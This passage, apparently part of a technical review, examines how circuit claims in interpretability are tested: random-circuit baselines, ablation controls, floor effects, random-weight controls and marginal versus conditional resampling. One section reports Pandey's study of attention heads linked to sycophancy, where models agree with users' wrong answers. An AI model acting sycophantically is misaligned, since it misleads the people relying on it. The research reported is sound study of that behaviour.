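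The test uses only ranks, so outscoring a random circuit by a little counts as much as outscoring it by a lot. A tester should therefore report the random circuits' scores along with the p-value.

### Results for the six circuits

Two of the circuits are synthetic. They come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are x.

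Researchers discovered the other four in trained models. The induction circuit is in a two-layer transformer. The docstring circuit is in a four-layer transformer and predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

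| Circuit | Share of inputs on which it outscores the model | p-value for independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reverse | exact copy | 1.000 | pass |
| Tracr, proportion | exact copy | 1.000 | pass |
| Induction | 0.03 | 0.669 | pass |
| IOI | 0.24 | 0.01 | fail |
| Greater-than | 0.07 | 0.000 | fail |
| Docstring | 0.10 | 0.01 | conflicting reports |

None of the discovered circuits passes the equivalence test, because the full model outscores each of them most of the time. Only the induction circuit passes the independence test. The greater-than circuit has the lowest p-value for independence, but its HSIC is so small that it rounds to zero. We can therefore infer little from a rejection about how much information remains in the complement.

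In the paper's summary table, a tick means that the circuit passed the test. The caption says instead that a tick means the test rejected the null hypothesis, which would be a failure in these three tests. The caption must be wrong, because the induction circuit has a tick for independence with p = 0.669 and the IOI circuit has a cross with p = 0.01.

The other contradiction concerns the docstring circuit, which the table and main text count as minimal. According to the appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the added ones. The main text also acknowledges that some of the docstring circuit's edges can be removed without any loss of faithfulness, and explains that the added edges all had effects close to zero. Until someone reruns the test, the docstring result is best left out of any count of minimal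 circuits.

Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the circuits cumulatively, starting with those that had the least effect. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's with little change in faithfulness. These figures are more useful than a verdict of "not minimal" because a researcher can use them to estimate roughly how much of each circuit is surplus. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not fall steadily as they removed more edges, which they connect to components such as the negative name movers.

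All four discovered circuits did much better on the sufficiency test. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%.

### When removing the whole model does less damage

The partial necessity test gave more puzzling results. Knocking out each of the four candidates did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits from its complement. When the random circuits came from the whole model, and so could share edges with the candidate, the docstring circuit failed the test.

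Shi and colleagues then knocked out larger random circuits, expecting the damage to increase with circuit size. But for IOI and greater-than, knocking out the complete model did less damage than knocking out the candidate alone. This happened only when they replaced activations with ones from counterfactual prompts. With zero ablation, the candidate's relative importance fell steadily as the random circuits grew.

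The replacement method may explain this. Replacing every activation with its value on a counterfactual prompt is the same as running the network on that prompt. For IOI, the counterfactual prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the logit difference between them should be near zero. Knocking out only the candidate mixes activations from two prompts, which may push the logit difference below zero. Damage is measured as distance from the full model's score, so −1 counts as worse than 0, even though a network at 0 has lost all information about the answer.

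Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge it, especially when the knock-out uses counterfactual activations. *Query Circuits* (2025) supports this by comparing circuits from several discovery methods, where each circuit explains a model's answer to a single question. Some circuits reproduced the model's behaviour on their own better than others, but their complements were all about as unfaithful as random circuits, so knock-out scores would have been similar for the good and the poor circuits.

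### The effect of circuit size

It is less remarkable than it sounds for a small circuit to beat random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Suppose that a task needs 50 particular edges and fails if any one is missing. A random circuit that keeps 90% of all edges, chosen uniformly, contains all 50 with a probability of about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Nearly every random circuit of that size therefore fails the task, and a candidate that contains the 50 edges will beat it.

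If the behaviour depends only on the candidate circuit, a random circuit should be as faithful as the candidate only when it contains the candidate. Shi and colleagues estimated the probability that a random circuit is as faithful as the candidate and the probability that it contains the candidate, and found that the two roughly matched across different sizes. The induction and docstring circuits performed similarly on the sufficiency test but had different probabilities of being contained in a random circuit. They took this as a sign that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal. The same reasoning limits how strict the test can be. If 20% of the random circuits contain the candidate, the tester should not require the candidate to beat more than 80% of them.

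Random circuits of the same size as the candidate are usually far too small to work. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that four language models use to tell living from non-living things. At the size where the discovered circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, random edge sets of the same size trailed it by 85.6% to 93.5%, so they preserved almost nothing. Ablating them also did far less damage than ablating the discovered circuit. Any circuit that carries part of the relevant signal will outperform random circuits this weak.

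Pooling results across circuit sizes can reverse a comparison. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery for IOI under thousands of combinations of settings and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved. Two discovered circuits led to different statements 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits of matching sizes, so the discovered circuits seemed less stable than chance. Large circuits lowered the random rate, because a random draw of 1,000 or more of the model's 32,491 edges touches all 156 heads and MLP layers, so every such circuit gets the same statement.

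When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the figures averaged 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. The discovered circuits were more stable at every size from 10 to 200 edges but less stable from 500 to 2,000, which the averages do not show. A tester should therefore report the comparison separately for each size.

The sampling procedure also affects which random circuits the candidate is compared with. Suppose each step of a random walk through GPT-2 small chooses uniformly among the components that can come next. From the embeddings there are 157 options (144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the output), so a path passes through a given first-layer head with probability 1/157. Every path eventually reaches the last layer's 12 heads, its MLP layer or the output, and is equally likely to reach any of these 14 components first. It therefore passes through a given last-layer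 head with probability 1/14, which is about 11 times as high. A candidate made of late heads would then be compared with more random circuits that share some of its components than a candidate made of early heads would.

### What the p-value does not cover

The sufficiency test's p-value accounts for the random draw of comparison circuits but not for the choice of prompts used to measure faithfulness. A candidate that beats 97 of 100 random circuits on 50 prompts might beat only 93 on another 50, and drawing more random circuits does not reduce this uncertainty. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* addresses this uncertainty by defining the target as an average over a stated population of both inputs and interventions, and giving an interval for that average.

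The candidate also has an advantage over the random circuits because researchers searched for it. If a researcher tries thousands of circuits and keeps the most faithful, that circuit will probably beat 96 of 100 random ones on the same prompts, even if its lead is partly luck. Testing on new prompts removes the part of the lead that comes from fitting the original prompts.

A sufficiency test also cannot single out one circuit as the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models and found that circuits with different edges did the same job. If several such circuits beat the random ones, the test gives no reason to prefer one over another.

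Faithfulness may also be unreliable for ranking good circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated discovery methods from 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. The more faithful circuit sometimes behaved worse on held-out prompts. The sufficiency test ranks circuits by faithfulness, so it relies on a measure that can put two serious candidates in the wrong order. A harder test would compare the circuit with optimised rivals or, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes, with the results of the same search on a network with random weights.

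The strict tests have the opposite weakness, because a circuit can pass them just because there is too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. With 20 prompts and a tolerated range of 40% to 60%, the equivalence test rejects a circuit only if it outscores the model on at most 3 prompts or at least 17. A circuit that outscores the model 24% of the time, as the IOI circuit did, would still pass about 74% of the time.

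The same concern applies to the induction circuit, the only discovered circuit that passed the independence test, because its dataset had only 40 text sequences. Anyone who claims independence should at least report the weakest dependence the test could have detected with that sample size.

### How later papers have used the tests

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied the sufficiency test to circuits from its own discovery method and lowered the passing threshold to beating 80% of random circuits. The circuits for IOI and greater-than passed against random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's size, and the docstring circuit passed at up to 80%. The discovered circuits contained 0.4%, 5.5% and 31.3% of the model's nodes. The paper drew its random circuits from all possible nodes instead of from random walks, so these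 figures are not directly comparable with those of Shi and colleagues.

The paper misstates its result when it calls its circuits "80% more faithful" than random ones. The 80% is the share of random circuits that a candidate must beat, and the test doesn't measure how much more faithful the candidate is. The test may also have used too few random circuits. The researchers repeated the sampling 10 times. If that means ten random circuits for each size, a candidate that beat all ten would have a p-value of 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, so no circuit could have passed at the 0.05 level. With a required share of 80%, a candidate can pass at that level only if it is compared with at least 14 random circuits.

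Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the results of Shi and colleagues as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. This fairly describes the idealized tests, but Shi and colleagues tested only four discovered circuits, two of them in toy models, and all four clearly beat random circuits.

Other researchers also use random circuits but report the size of the difference instead of a rank. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for attention heads that influence how the language model Pythia-410M weighs conflicting reports. They selected eight heads using artificial prompts made of repeated symbols, then ablated them while the model read prompts in ordinary English and judged which of two statements had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with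 the same number of heads in each layer.

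## Matching the controls to the claim

The eight heads that Li and colleagues ablated did about ten times as much damage as random heads from the same layers. This rules out one rival explanation, that any eight heads from those layers would have done the same. It doesn't rule out that the eight heads matter for everything the model does, which takes a different control. Each common control removes one rival explanation and leaves others standing:

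| Control | Rival explanation it removes | What might still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of the same size | Ablating any set of this size would do it | The chosen heads are in layers where every head matters |
| Random sets from the same layers | Ablating anything in these layers would do it | The chosen heads matter for every task |
| A second, off-target task | The ablation damages everything | The heads serve the task in some way other than the claimed one |
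| The same network with random weights | The method finds this in any network | Training changed the network but did not produce the claimed mechanism |

A tester can write down the claim, list the other ways the same result could arise, and run a control for each.

### Ablating the wrong numbers

Controls help little if the ablation removes something other than the intended head. Juli Huang found such an error while auditing existing code for GPT-2 small, and describes it in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* In each layer, GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector, with 64 numbers per head. It then multiplies this vector by the output projection matrix to get the layer's update to the residual stream, so every number in the update can depend on all 12 heads.

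The faulty code zeroed 64 numbers of the projection's output. The projection mixes the heads together, so the code removed all the heads' contributions to an arbitrary part of the stream. The correct method zeroes the head's 64 numbers before the projection.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The prompt consists of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth. A head's effect is how much ablating it lowers the log-probability of the right word, in nats (natural logarithm units). Across the 144 heads, the two methods' effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no head in common.

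Random controls would probably not have exposed the mistake. If the tester had ablated the control heads with the same faulty code, the slices that did the most damage on one set of prompts could still have done more damage than random slices on another. Huang's code instead includes direct tests, which check that the ablation zeroes exactly the requested head's numbers before the projection, that it does not change the other heads' numbers, and that removing it restores the original output.

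### Floors and ceilings

A control can also fail because its measure is already near its maximum or minimum. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0% of the off-target prompts, which are sums such as "Q: 7+5=". Accuracy on the sums therefore cannot fall. On the copying task, an ablation can greatly lower the probability of the right word without changing the model's first choice, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Log-probability can change in both cases, so Huang used it to select and test the heads.

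A floor effect on the off-target task is especially misleading because it makes general damage look specific to the target task. Suppose a tester ablates heads that the model needs for all text. Copying accuracy falls, arithmetic accuracy stays at 0%, and the tester wrongly concludes that the heads serve only copying.

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) found two cases where ablating attention heads barely changed accuracy but substantially reduced the logit difference. The study tested three language models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. On the greater-than task, ablating the five heads in OLMo 1B that attend most to the start year lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points from 99.6%, but reduced the gap between the logits of valid and invalid years from about 5 to about 3. On the IOI task, ablating S-inhibition heads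 in OLMoE left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

Researchers can also use floor and ceiling effects to excuse a failed prediction. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied heads that respond to false statements and influence sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. Zeroing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement from 28% to 81%. In Llama-3.3-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages raised the rate by only 3 points, which Pandey attributes to the low starting rate of 3.5%. But a low starting rate leaves plenty of room for an increase, and a different intervention on the same model raised the rate by 27 points.

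Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong answer before the heads were zeroed, so the test could detect a decrease in agreement but not an increase. Zeroing the heads lowered the agreement rate by 61 percentage points. A ceiling or floor can explain a null result only if the expected change was toward it.

### Chosen heads against random heads

Huang split 200 copying prompts into two halves, picked the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and measured them again on the second. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, which averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets had an average effect as large as that of the chosen five.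 Both p-values were 0.001, about the lowest possible with 1,000 draws. The result was similar in DistilGPT2, where the chosen heads averaged 0.586 nats and the two kinds of random set averaged 0.080 and 0.054.

These p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. Huang chose the five heads for their large effects, and the ranking of all 144 heads barely changed from one half of the prompts to the other (rank correlation 0.974). The layer-matched sets contained only heads that had ranked below all five on the first half. If the ranking had been exactly the same on the second half, no layer-matched set could have had a larger effect than the five, whatever the heads compute. Any network whose heads differ reliably in importance, perhaps even one with random weights, would pass this comparison.

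The comparison does rule out luck on the first 100 prompts as the reason the five heads ranked highest. To learn more than that some heads matter more than others, a tester needs a comparison in which the chosen heads might not come out ahead. One option is to choose heads by something other than how much damage ablating them does. Xu picks heads by where they attend, then ablates them, and finds that some do the opposite of what their attention suggests.

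One of the tasks uses prompts like "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". In Pythia 1B, ablating the five heads that seemed to look up the right city raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

### Damage to other tasks

To test whether the five copying heads matter specifically for copying, Huang compared how much ablating them hurt copying and arithmetic. Ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats and that of the right sum by 0.273 nats, a difference of 0.139. For random sets of heads, the average difference was 0.011, and the p-value for a difference of at least 0.139 was 0.078.

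Huang then committed in advance to one larger run, with 500 examples per task, and reported it regardless of the outcome. The difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. On DistilGPT2 the heads did seem specific to copying, with a difference of 0.492 and a p-value of 0.001.

There is good evidence that the five heads in GPT-2 small affect copying, but little evidence that they affect it more than they affect other text. Four of them are in the first two layers, where damage is likely to spread to everything the model does later. Huang therefore does not claim that the heads compute the copying. The larger run also doesn't prove that they are general-purpose heads.

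Arithmetic was also a poor choice of off-target task. An average log-probability of −7.44 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,700, so the model had no ability at these sums for an ablation to damage. A better off-target task would use prompts of a similar form and be one that the model does well but that does not need the claimed computation.

Ordinary text can serve this purpose. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a model with 51 million parameters on simple stories mixed with a recall task, in which the model has to repeat a code word from earlier in the text. Xu selected four first-layer heads by how varied their outputs became during training. Ablating different sets of first-layer heads in the trained model gave these results:

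| Heads ablated | Accuracy on the recall task | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84% | 1.71 |
| the four chosen heads | 15% | 1.82 |
| four other heads | 85% | 1.80 |
| all 16 heads | 13% | 3.96 |

Ablating the four chosen heads damaged performance on ordinary text almost as much as ablating the four others, but only ablating the chosen heads damaged recall, so general damage can't explain the result. Compared with ablating the whole layer (last row), ablating the chosen heads removed nearly as much recall accuracy but left most of the layer's general language ability intact.

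A tester can also build the off-target comparison into each test item. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested heads that supposedly carry information from the picture in models that take both images and text. They stopped sets of 100 heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They then subtracted the fall on a second image that showed none of the possible answers. The subtraction made little difference because the fall on the second image was always near zero. This control had the same problem as Huang's sums, since the model was presumably already guessing on the second image and the probability could hardly fall further.

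Kadir and Sonntag therefore added two better controls. The first used sets of heads that ought to cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. These scored at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the most important discovered set. For the second, they gave the model a grid of four pictures and hid either the picture with the answer or another of the same size from the same heads. General damage affects both versions equally, so it cancels out. On this test, sets selected by attention from the words of the question scored between 0.19 and 0.38, while sets selected by attention from the prompt's last token scored below 0.01.

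### Why one random control is not enough

Many papers compare the chosen heads with a single random set. This is reliable only if different random sets would give similar results, and testers can't check that with only one set.

Xu reports that Pythia 1B is right 4.05% of the time on an induction task with random tokens. When Xu ablated random heads from the same layers as the candidate circuit, accuracy rose to 36.05%. Eight more random seeds averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%. Ablating the circuit itself takes accuracy to zero. A tester who ran only one seed might have concluded that these layers suppress the behaviour (from the 36.05% result) or that ablating random heads does nearly as much damage as ablating the circuit (from the 0.65% result). Xu ran several further ablations to explain the 36.05% result and found no consistent mechanism.

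In OLMo 1B, by contrast, the eight extra seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points, and the original control was typical. Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But a small effect in one draw doesn't mean other draws would also have small effects. In Pythia 1B, a first draw close to 4% would have raised no suspicion, although the standard deviation across seeds was 8.2 points.

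Scores can vary widely between random sets even when the sets closely match the chosen one. In a second experiment, Kadir and Sonntag forced heads to attend to one part of the image and measured whether the model's answer followed, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random sets from identical layers differed by up to 1.1, and single draws ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. None of the 12 discovered sets did significantly better than its random counterparts. Two earlier papers had each validated such heads against one random set, which could have made the same heads look excellent or useless depending on the draw. Kadir and Sonntag's own checks on five further models also rely on one draw per set, a limitation they acknowledge.

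Later, Xu used ten random sets for each comparison, which changed some of the conclusions. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B lowered IOI accuracy by 32 points. The original control had raised it by 5, so Xu called the ratio between the two effects infinite. The ten random sets lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, for a ratio of 4.8.

Ratios of this kind are unreliable when the controls have almost no effect. Xu's largest finite ratio is 34, for name mover heads in OLMoE, which lowered accuracy by 18 points against an average of 0.5 for the controls. The ten controls had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so a 95% interval for their average effect runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 3. The ratio could therefore be as low as 4, and it has no upper limit. The difference of 17.5 points, which is 3.4 times the standard deviation of the controls, is more informative.

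### When every head in the layer matters

Matching controls by layer matters most when the layers differ most. On Xu's task of continuing a series such as days of the week, OLMo 1B was correct 80.5% of the time, and ablating the five chosen heads, all in the first layer, reduced its accuracy to zero. Ablating ten random sets of five other first-layer heads lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so the chosen heads did only 1.4 times as much damage. A control drawn from the whole model might well have hidden this. With the single control Xu had tried earlier, the ratio appeared to be 2.

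Xu explains that first-layer heads do essential processing of the input, so removing any five of them is destructive. The ratio also could not have exceeded 1.4, whatever the chosen heads do, because ablating them reduced accuracy to its floor. Ablating one head at a time, or measuring logits instead of accuracy, might have distinguished the chosen heads from the others in the layer.

The same task in Pythia 1B gave an even weaker result. The chosen heads lowered accuracy by 38 points, but at least one random set of heads from the same layers lowered it by 73.

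A second possible explanation for a close result against layer-matched controls is that the controls contain other parts of the same mechanism. In OLMoE, ablating the heads Xu identified for induction removed all 4.8 points of accuracy, while ablating random heads from the same layers removed 3.5. Xu attributes this to the many related heads in those layers. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester can measure how ablating the control heads affects an off-target task. If these heads are part of the mechanism, ablating them should damage the original task more than the off-target one.

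Two tasks can also appear to use the same heads only because they rely on the same layers. Pandey ranked the 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B by how strongly they respond in sycophancy prompts, then again for judging plain factual statements. The two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, whereas two random lists of 15 would share about one (15²/208). But Gemma-2-2B has 8 heads per layer. If both tasks relied on the same two layers, the lists would come from the same 16 heads and would share at least 14, even if the tasks had nothing else in common.

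Pandey therefore used a layer-stratified permutation test. It shuffles the heads' labels within each layer, which keeps the number of top-ranked heads in each layer fixed, and counts how often the shuffled lists overlap as much as the real ones. With 10,000 shuffles per model, the p-value was below 0.0001 for all eight models, so shared layers can't explain the overlap.

The heads might still rank high for both tasks because they rank high for every task. When Pandey replaced the factual task with a similar one that involved no judgement of correctness, 5 of the 15 heads still overlapped. An overlap of 5 would be significant against random lists (p ≈ 0.002), even though the tasks no longer share the feature of interest. This makes 5 a better baseline than chance, and the original overlap of 13 is still well above it.

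Some heads also have a large effect just because their output weights are large. Pandey tested this by zeroing random heads whose output weights were as large as those of the shared heads, and compared the resulting shifts in the logit difference:

| Model | Shared heads | Random heads, same number | Random heads, same weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.47 | 0.73 | 2.98 |
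| Mistral-7B | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

In Mistral-7B, the shared heads look very unusual when compared with an equal number of other heads, but heads with equally large weights have two thirds of their effect. In Gemma-2-2B, most of the gap between the shared heads and the controls remains after matching on weight size.

A tester should match the controls on any property that could cause the damage without the claimed mechanism, but not on the mechanism itself. If someone matched the controls for the IOI name movers on how strongly they copy names, the controls would be other name movers, and a real circuit would fail the test.

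### The same method on a random network

All the controls so far come from the network under study. They can't reveal whether the method would have produced an equally convincing result in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for them. The paper argues that interpretability methods have a similar problem, and its appendix describes a test for it:

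1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well the resulting explanation fits.
2. Give the same architecture new random weights.
3. Apply the whole method again, including any search or training, and record the fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and compute a p-value from the share of random networks whose explanations fit at least as well as the original.

Step 3 has to include the search because a flexible search can find a good fit in many networks. If the tester only transferred the finished circuit to random networks, the circuit would almost certainly fail, but that failure would provide little evidence about the method.

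The paper's main example uses BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes trained the same way on 20 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network's activations still carry information about which words it received, which is probably enough to classify many reviews.

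With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained model had to beat all 20 for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level. It did not, but this is weak evidence that training added nothing, especially since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. In a second experiment, probes for parts of speech remained significant in the middle layers, so some findings do pass the test.

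*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. Several common measures of how interpretable these features are did not always clearly separate trained transformers from random ones. One proposed reason is that the input text already has a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve. A high score may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network learned.

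For circuits, the outcome depends heavily on the choice of statistic. A network with random weights can't do the IOI task, so if circuits are scored by the logit difference they produce, almost any circuit from a trained model will beat one from a random network. Scoring circuits by how closely they reproduce their own network's output is a harder test. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, exhaustive searches in toy models have found many incompatible explanations that fit, including in random networks.

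The paper calls even a correct version of this test "a low bar". If a result passes, the trained network differs from random ones in some way the statistic detects, but training on an unrelated task might have produced the same difference. The paper overstates the test's protection when it says no such artefacts can remain after full randomisation. At the 0.05 level, up to 5% of random networks would still pass.

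*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several stricter alternatives, each of which removes less of what the network has learned. In an experiment on Pythia-160m, the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the later layers, to test whether those layers add to the information about places' locations already in the embeddings. By the final layers, the trained model clearly outperformed this control. Other options are to randomise a single block, rotate activations at random, or use a partly trained checkpoint. For a circuit claim, a checkpoint from shortly before the network learned the task would be a demanding control, because it already processes ordinary text but lacks the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain.

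## Choosing the replacement activations: marginal or conditional resampling

Every ablation score, for a candidate circuit or a control, also depends on which replacement activations the tester writes into the ablated components. These activations differ in how much information they retain about the current prompt.

Let f(x, a) be the network's output on input x when the tester sets a component's activation to a, and let A(x) be the activation it would have had anyway. Let D(x, a) be the difference between f(x, a) and the unaltered output f(x, A(x)), for instance the absolute change in the logit difference. If X is a random input from the task, each kind of replacement estimates a different expectation:

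| Replacement | Quantity estimated | What it keeps of the current input |
|---|---|---|
| A constant c | E[D(X, c)] | nothing |
| A draw from the whole dataset | E[D(X, A(X′))], with X′ independent of X | nothing |
| A paired counterfactual prompt π(X) | E[D(X, A(π(X)))] | everything that π leaves unchanged |
| A draw among inputs sharing a property h | E[D(X, A(X′))], with X′ drawn so that h(X′) = h(X) | the property |
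| A draw given all other activations B(X) | E[D(X, A′)], with A′ drawn from the distribution of A(X) given B(X) | whatever the other activations reveal |

Drawing from the whole dataset is marginal resampling, and the methods in the last two rows are forms of conditional resampling. The rows are only roughly ordered, because a counterfactual prompt that changes one word keeps more of the original prompt than a draw that shares a single property with it.

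Even a replacement activation meant to be constant can contain information about the input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) averaged activations separately for each token position. IOI prompts differ in length and only the longest reach the last positions, so an average there can be close to one prompt's own activation. They therefore pooled the late positions.

### Two activations that usually agree

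Suppose two activations are each +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and they agree on 90% of inputs. The output is the first activation, plus 3 whenever the two disagree. The tester resamples the second activation and records the absolute change in the output.

With marginal resampling, the new value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it differs from the old one half the time. When it does, the output changes by 3, because an agreement becomes a disagreement or the reverse. The average change is therefore 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

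With conditional resampling, the tester draws a value that agrees with the first activation 90% of the time. The new value differs from the old one only if exactly one of them agrees with the first activation, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The average change is 0.18 × 3 = 0.54.

Now suppose the two activations always agree. Marginal resampling still changes the output by 1.5 on average, since half the draws create a disagreement. Conditional resampling does not change the output, because it can only draw the original value.

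The figures differ because marginal resampling measures whether the output depends on the second activation at all, including in combinations that never occur naturally, while conditional resampling measures whether the second activation adds anything on natural inputs that the first doesn't already determine. If the two activations always agree on natural inputs, the network contains a disagreement detector that those inputs never trigger. Someone explaining the network's behaviour on those inputs can ignore the detector, but someone planning to edit the network needs to account for it.

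Marginal resampling raises the average output from 0.3 to 1.5. Conditional resampling leaves the joint distribution of the two activations unchanged, so the average stays at 0.3 even though many individual outputs change. The tester therefore has to compare outputs input by input, as with causal scrubbing.

### The case for marginal draws

Statisticians have debated the same choice for the input features of predictive models. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal draws from four premises:

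1. The question is how an algorithm produces its output. The algorithm's inputs cause that output, whatever the causal relations among the real-world quantities they describe.
2. To measure what some inputs contribute, we imagine setting them by hand and dropping the rest. This is an intervention on the algorithm.
3. Setting an input by hand breaks its statistical link to the others, so the dropped inputs keep their usual joint distribution.
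4. An input that the algorithm ignores should get no credit.

The first three premises lead to the formula E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]. Here X_T are the inputs held fixed, X_rest are the dropped inputs, and "do" marks a value that is set rather than observed. The dropped inputs are drawn from their joint distribution, so they stay consistent with one another. For a circuit, this corresponds to taking all the replacement activations from one donor prompt.

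Their example for the fourth premise has two binary inputs that are always equal and an algorithm that returns the first. They assign credit using Shapley values, which average how much each input shifts the expected output over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. When both inputs are 1, the expected output is 1/2 before either is known. With conditional draws, learning the second input before the first raises the expected output to 1, because the inputs are always equal, and learning it after the first adds nothing. The second input therefore gets a credit of 1/4 although the algorithm never uses it, whereas with marginal draws it gets 0.

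The same error can occur when testing whether a circuit is sufficient. Suppose the tester keeps only the second input and redraws the first given the second. The output is always correct, so a circuit containing only an unused component would pass. If the tester instead ablates only the unused component, marginal and conditional draws both correctly show no effect. Conditional draws are therefore riskier for ablating everything outside a circuit than for ablating a single component.

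Janzing and colleagues add little to this argument with their simulations. They use linear functions and define an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean. For linear functions, marginal draws give exactly this quantity, so the simulations could not have favoured conditional draws.

### The objection from extrapolation

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object to a standard importance measure that shuffles one feature among the observations and records how much the model's error grows. Shuffling is a form of marginal resampling. Their argument also has four steps:

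1. A flexible model learns from the data it has, and little constrains its predictions elsewhere.
2. When features depend on each other, shuffling one creates combinations with little or no data nearby. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling produces pregnant men.
3. The importance score then partly measures how the model happens to extrapolate.
4. Such a score is misleading about which features matter.

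They tested this on simulated data with ten features and known coefficients. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the first two of these had a correlation of 0.9. For both random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated two above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking was correct when the features were independent. It was also correct for linear models with the correlated features, because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

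In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended only on the first of two correlated features, but a random forest's predictions also varied with the second at points away from the data. By the standard of Janzing and colleagues, the forest uses the second feature there, and the shuffling score correctly reflects that. Hooker and Mentch count the score as wrong because the second feature has no effect on the outcome. They mostly disagree about whether the score should describe the model or the data.

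Circuit claims are about the model, which is a reason to use marginal draws. But these claims usually concern how the network handles natural inputs, and marginal draws can put it in states that natural inputs never produce. Its behaviour in those states may be irrelevant even if it is measured accurately, so the objection about extrapolation still applies, though for a different reason.

### Replies and restricted permutations

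Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, defends marginal draws by showing that conditional ones treat a correlation as if it were causation in both directions. With two correlated features, the conditional Shapley values equal the average of two causal analyses, one for each direction of influence between the features. This argument is stronger for networks because the tester knows the causal order, and two heads in the same layer can't influence each other, however strongly their outputs correlate.

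*On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) examines how marginal Shapley values depend on a model's outputs for impossible inputs. In the main example, the output is a piecewise linear function of one feature, with a change of slope at zero, and a second feature records whether the first is positive. Marginal resampling can pair a negative first feature with a second feature that marks it as positive. A formula and a decision tree can give the same output for every possible input and still get different Shapley values, because they extrapolate differently to the impossible ones.

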